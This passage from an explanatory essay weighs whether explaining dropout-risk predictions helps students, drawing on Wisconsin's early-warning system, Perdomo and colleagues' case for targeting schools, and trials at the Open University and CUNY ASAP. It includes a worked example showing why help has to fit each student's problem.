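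The evidence on teachers' expectations is older. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to make rapid progress. They had picked the names at random, yet some of the youngest pupils on the list gained more than their classmates. Later research has mostly found that such effects are real but small. The effects of low expectations are harder to study this way, because it would be unethical to tell teachers that randomly chosen children are going to fail.

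Nobody appears to have tested whether an explanation makes a risk label less harmful. An explanation might well help if it points to something the student can change, since "You have missed six quizzes" is less upsetting than "high risk". However, the Wisconsin models also used race, gender and family income, and a faithful explanation would sometimes have had to list them. A school could leave them out to spare the student, but then the explanation would not be faithful to the model.

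### Is the shortage one of reasons or of help?

Sceptics can argue that explanations address the wrong problem, because schools mostly know who is struggling, and often why, but have too few tutors and counsellors to do much about it. Perdomo and colleagues think this may be one reason the effect in Wisconsin was so uncertain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state never prescribed what schools should do with the scores.

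Perdomo and colleagues go further and question whether schools need individual predictions at all. In Wisconsin, knowing a student's school and district is nearly enough to predict whether she will graduate, because the districts are so unequal. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers calculate that giving extra resources to such schools would raise graduation rates as much as giving them to students picked out by their scores. Nobody would then need to explain an "individual probability of dropout". Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". He and his co-authors warn that it may not work in places with a different social make-up, such as New York City.

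Trials of giving students extra help support the sceptics. In 2020 Herodotou and colleagues reported on 630 Open University students with a low predicted chance of finishing their course. Support staff contacted a random half of them by text, phone and email, and significantly more of the contacted students stayed than of the others. All 630 had a prediction, so only the help could have made the difference. At the City University of New York, the ASAP programme gave students from low-income families frequent meetings with an adviser, tutoring, free travel and money for fees. In a trial with 896 students, 40% of those in the programme graduated within three years, compared with 22% of the others. ASAP did not use individual risk scores.

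Help has to fit the student's problem. Suppose Lena's college warns 80 students. Half don't understand the material, and half have jobs that leave them no time to study. A tutorial would get 30% of the first group through the course and do nothing for the second, while extra time for assignments would do the reverse.

| Help available | Extra passes if staff assign it at random | Extra passes if staff know each student's problem |
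|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 tutorials | 1.5 | 3 |
| 40 tutorials and 40 extensions | 12 | 24 |

In this example, knowing the problem doubles the benefit. Reasons are most useful where there is plenty of help of several kinds, and useless where there is none. Perdomo and colleagues' case for targeting schools assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. Their case becomes weaker as the right help differs more from one student to the next.

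But the reply needs a reason that distinguishes the two halves of the group. Students in both halves have missed quizzes and watched videos late, so SHAP could give all 80 of them much the same chart. The difference between them isn't in the college's data, and a tutor finds it by asking them. An explanation of the model can at best suggest what to ask about. For now, the sceptics have the stronger case about early warnings. Their case is weaker for practice software, where the explanation can show a student which concept to work on and the next exercise is already there.

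Better records would help show whether explanations improve teaching and learning. If a college recorded what its tutors did after each warning, it could see which kind of help worked for which students, and whether tutors who had read the reasons for a warning chose different help. Wisconsin ran its system for 11 years and, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, never systematically collected data on how schools responded.
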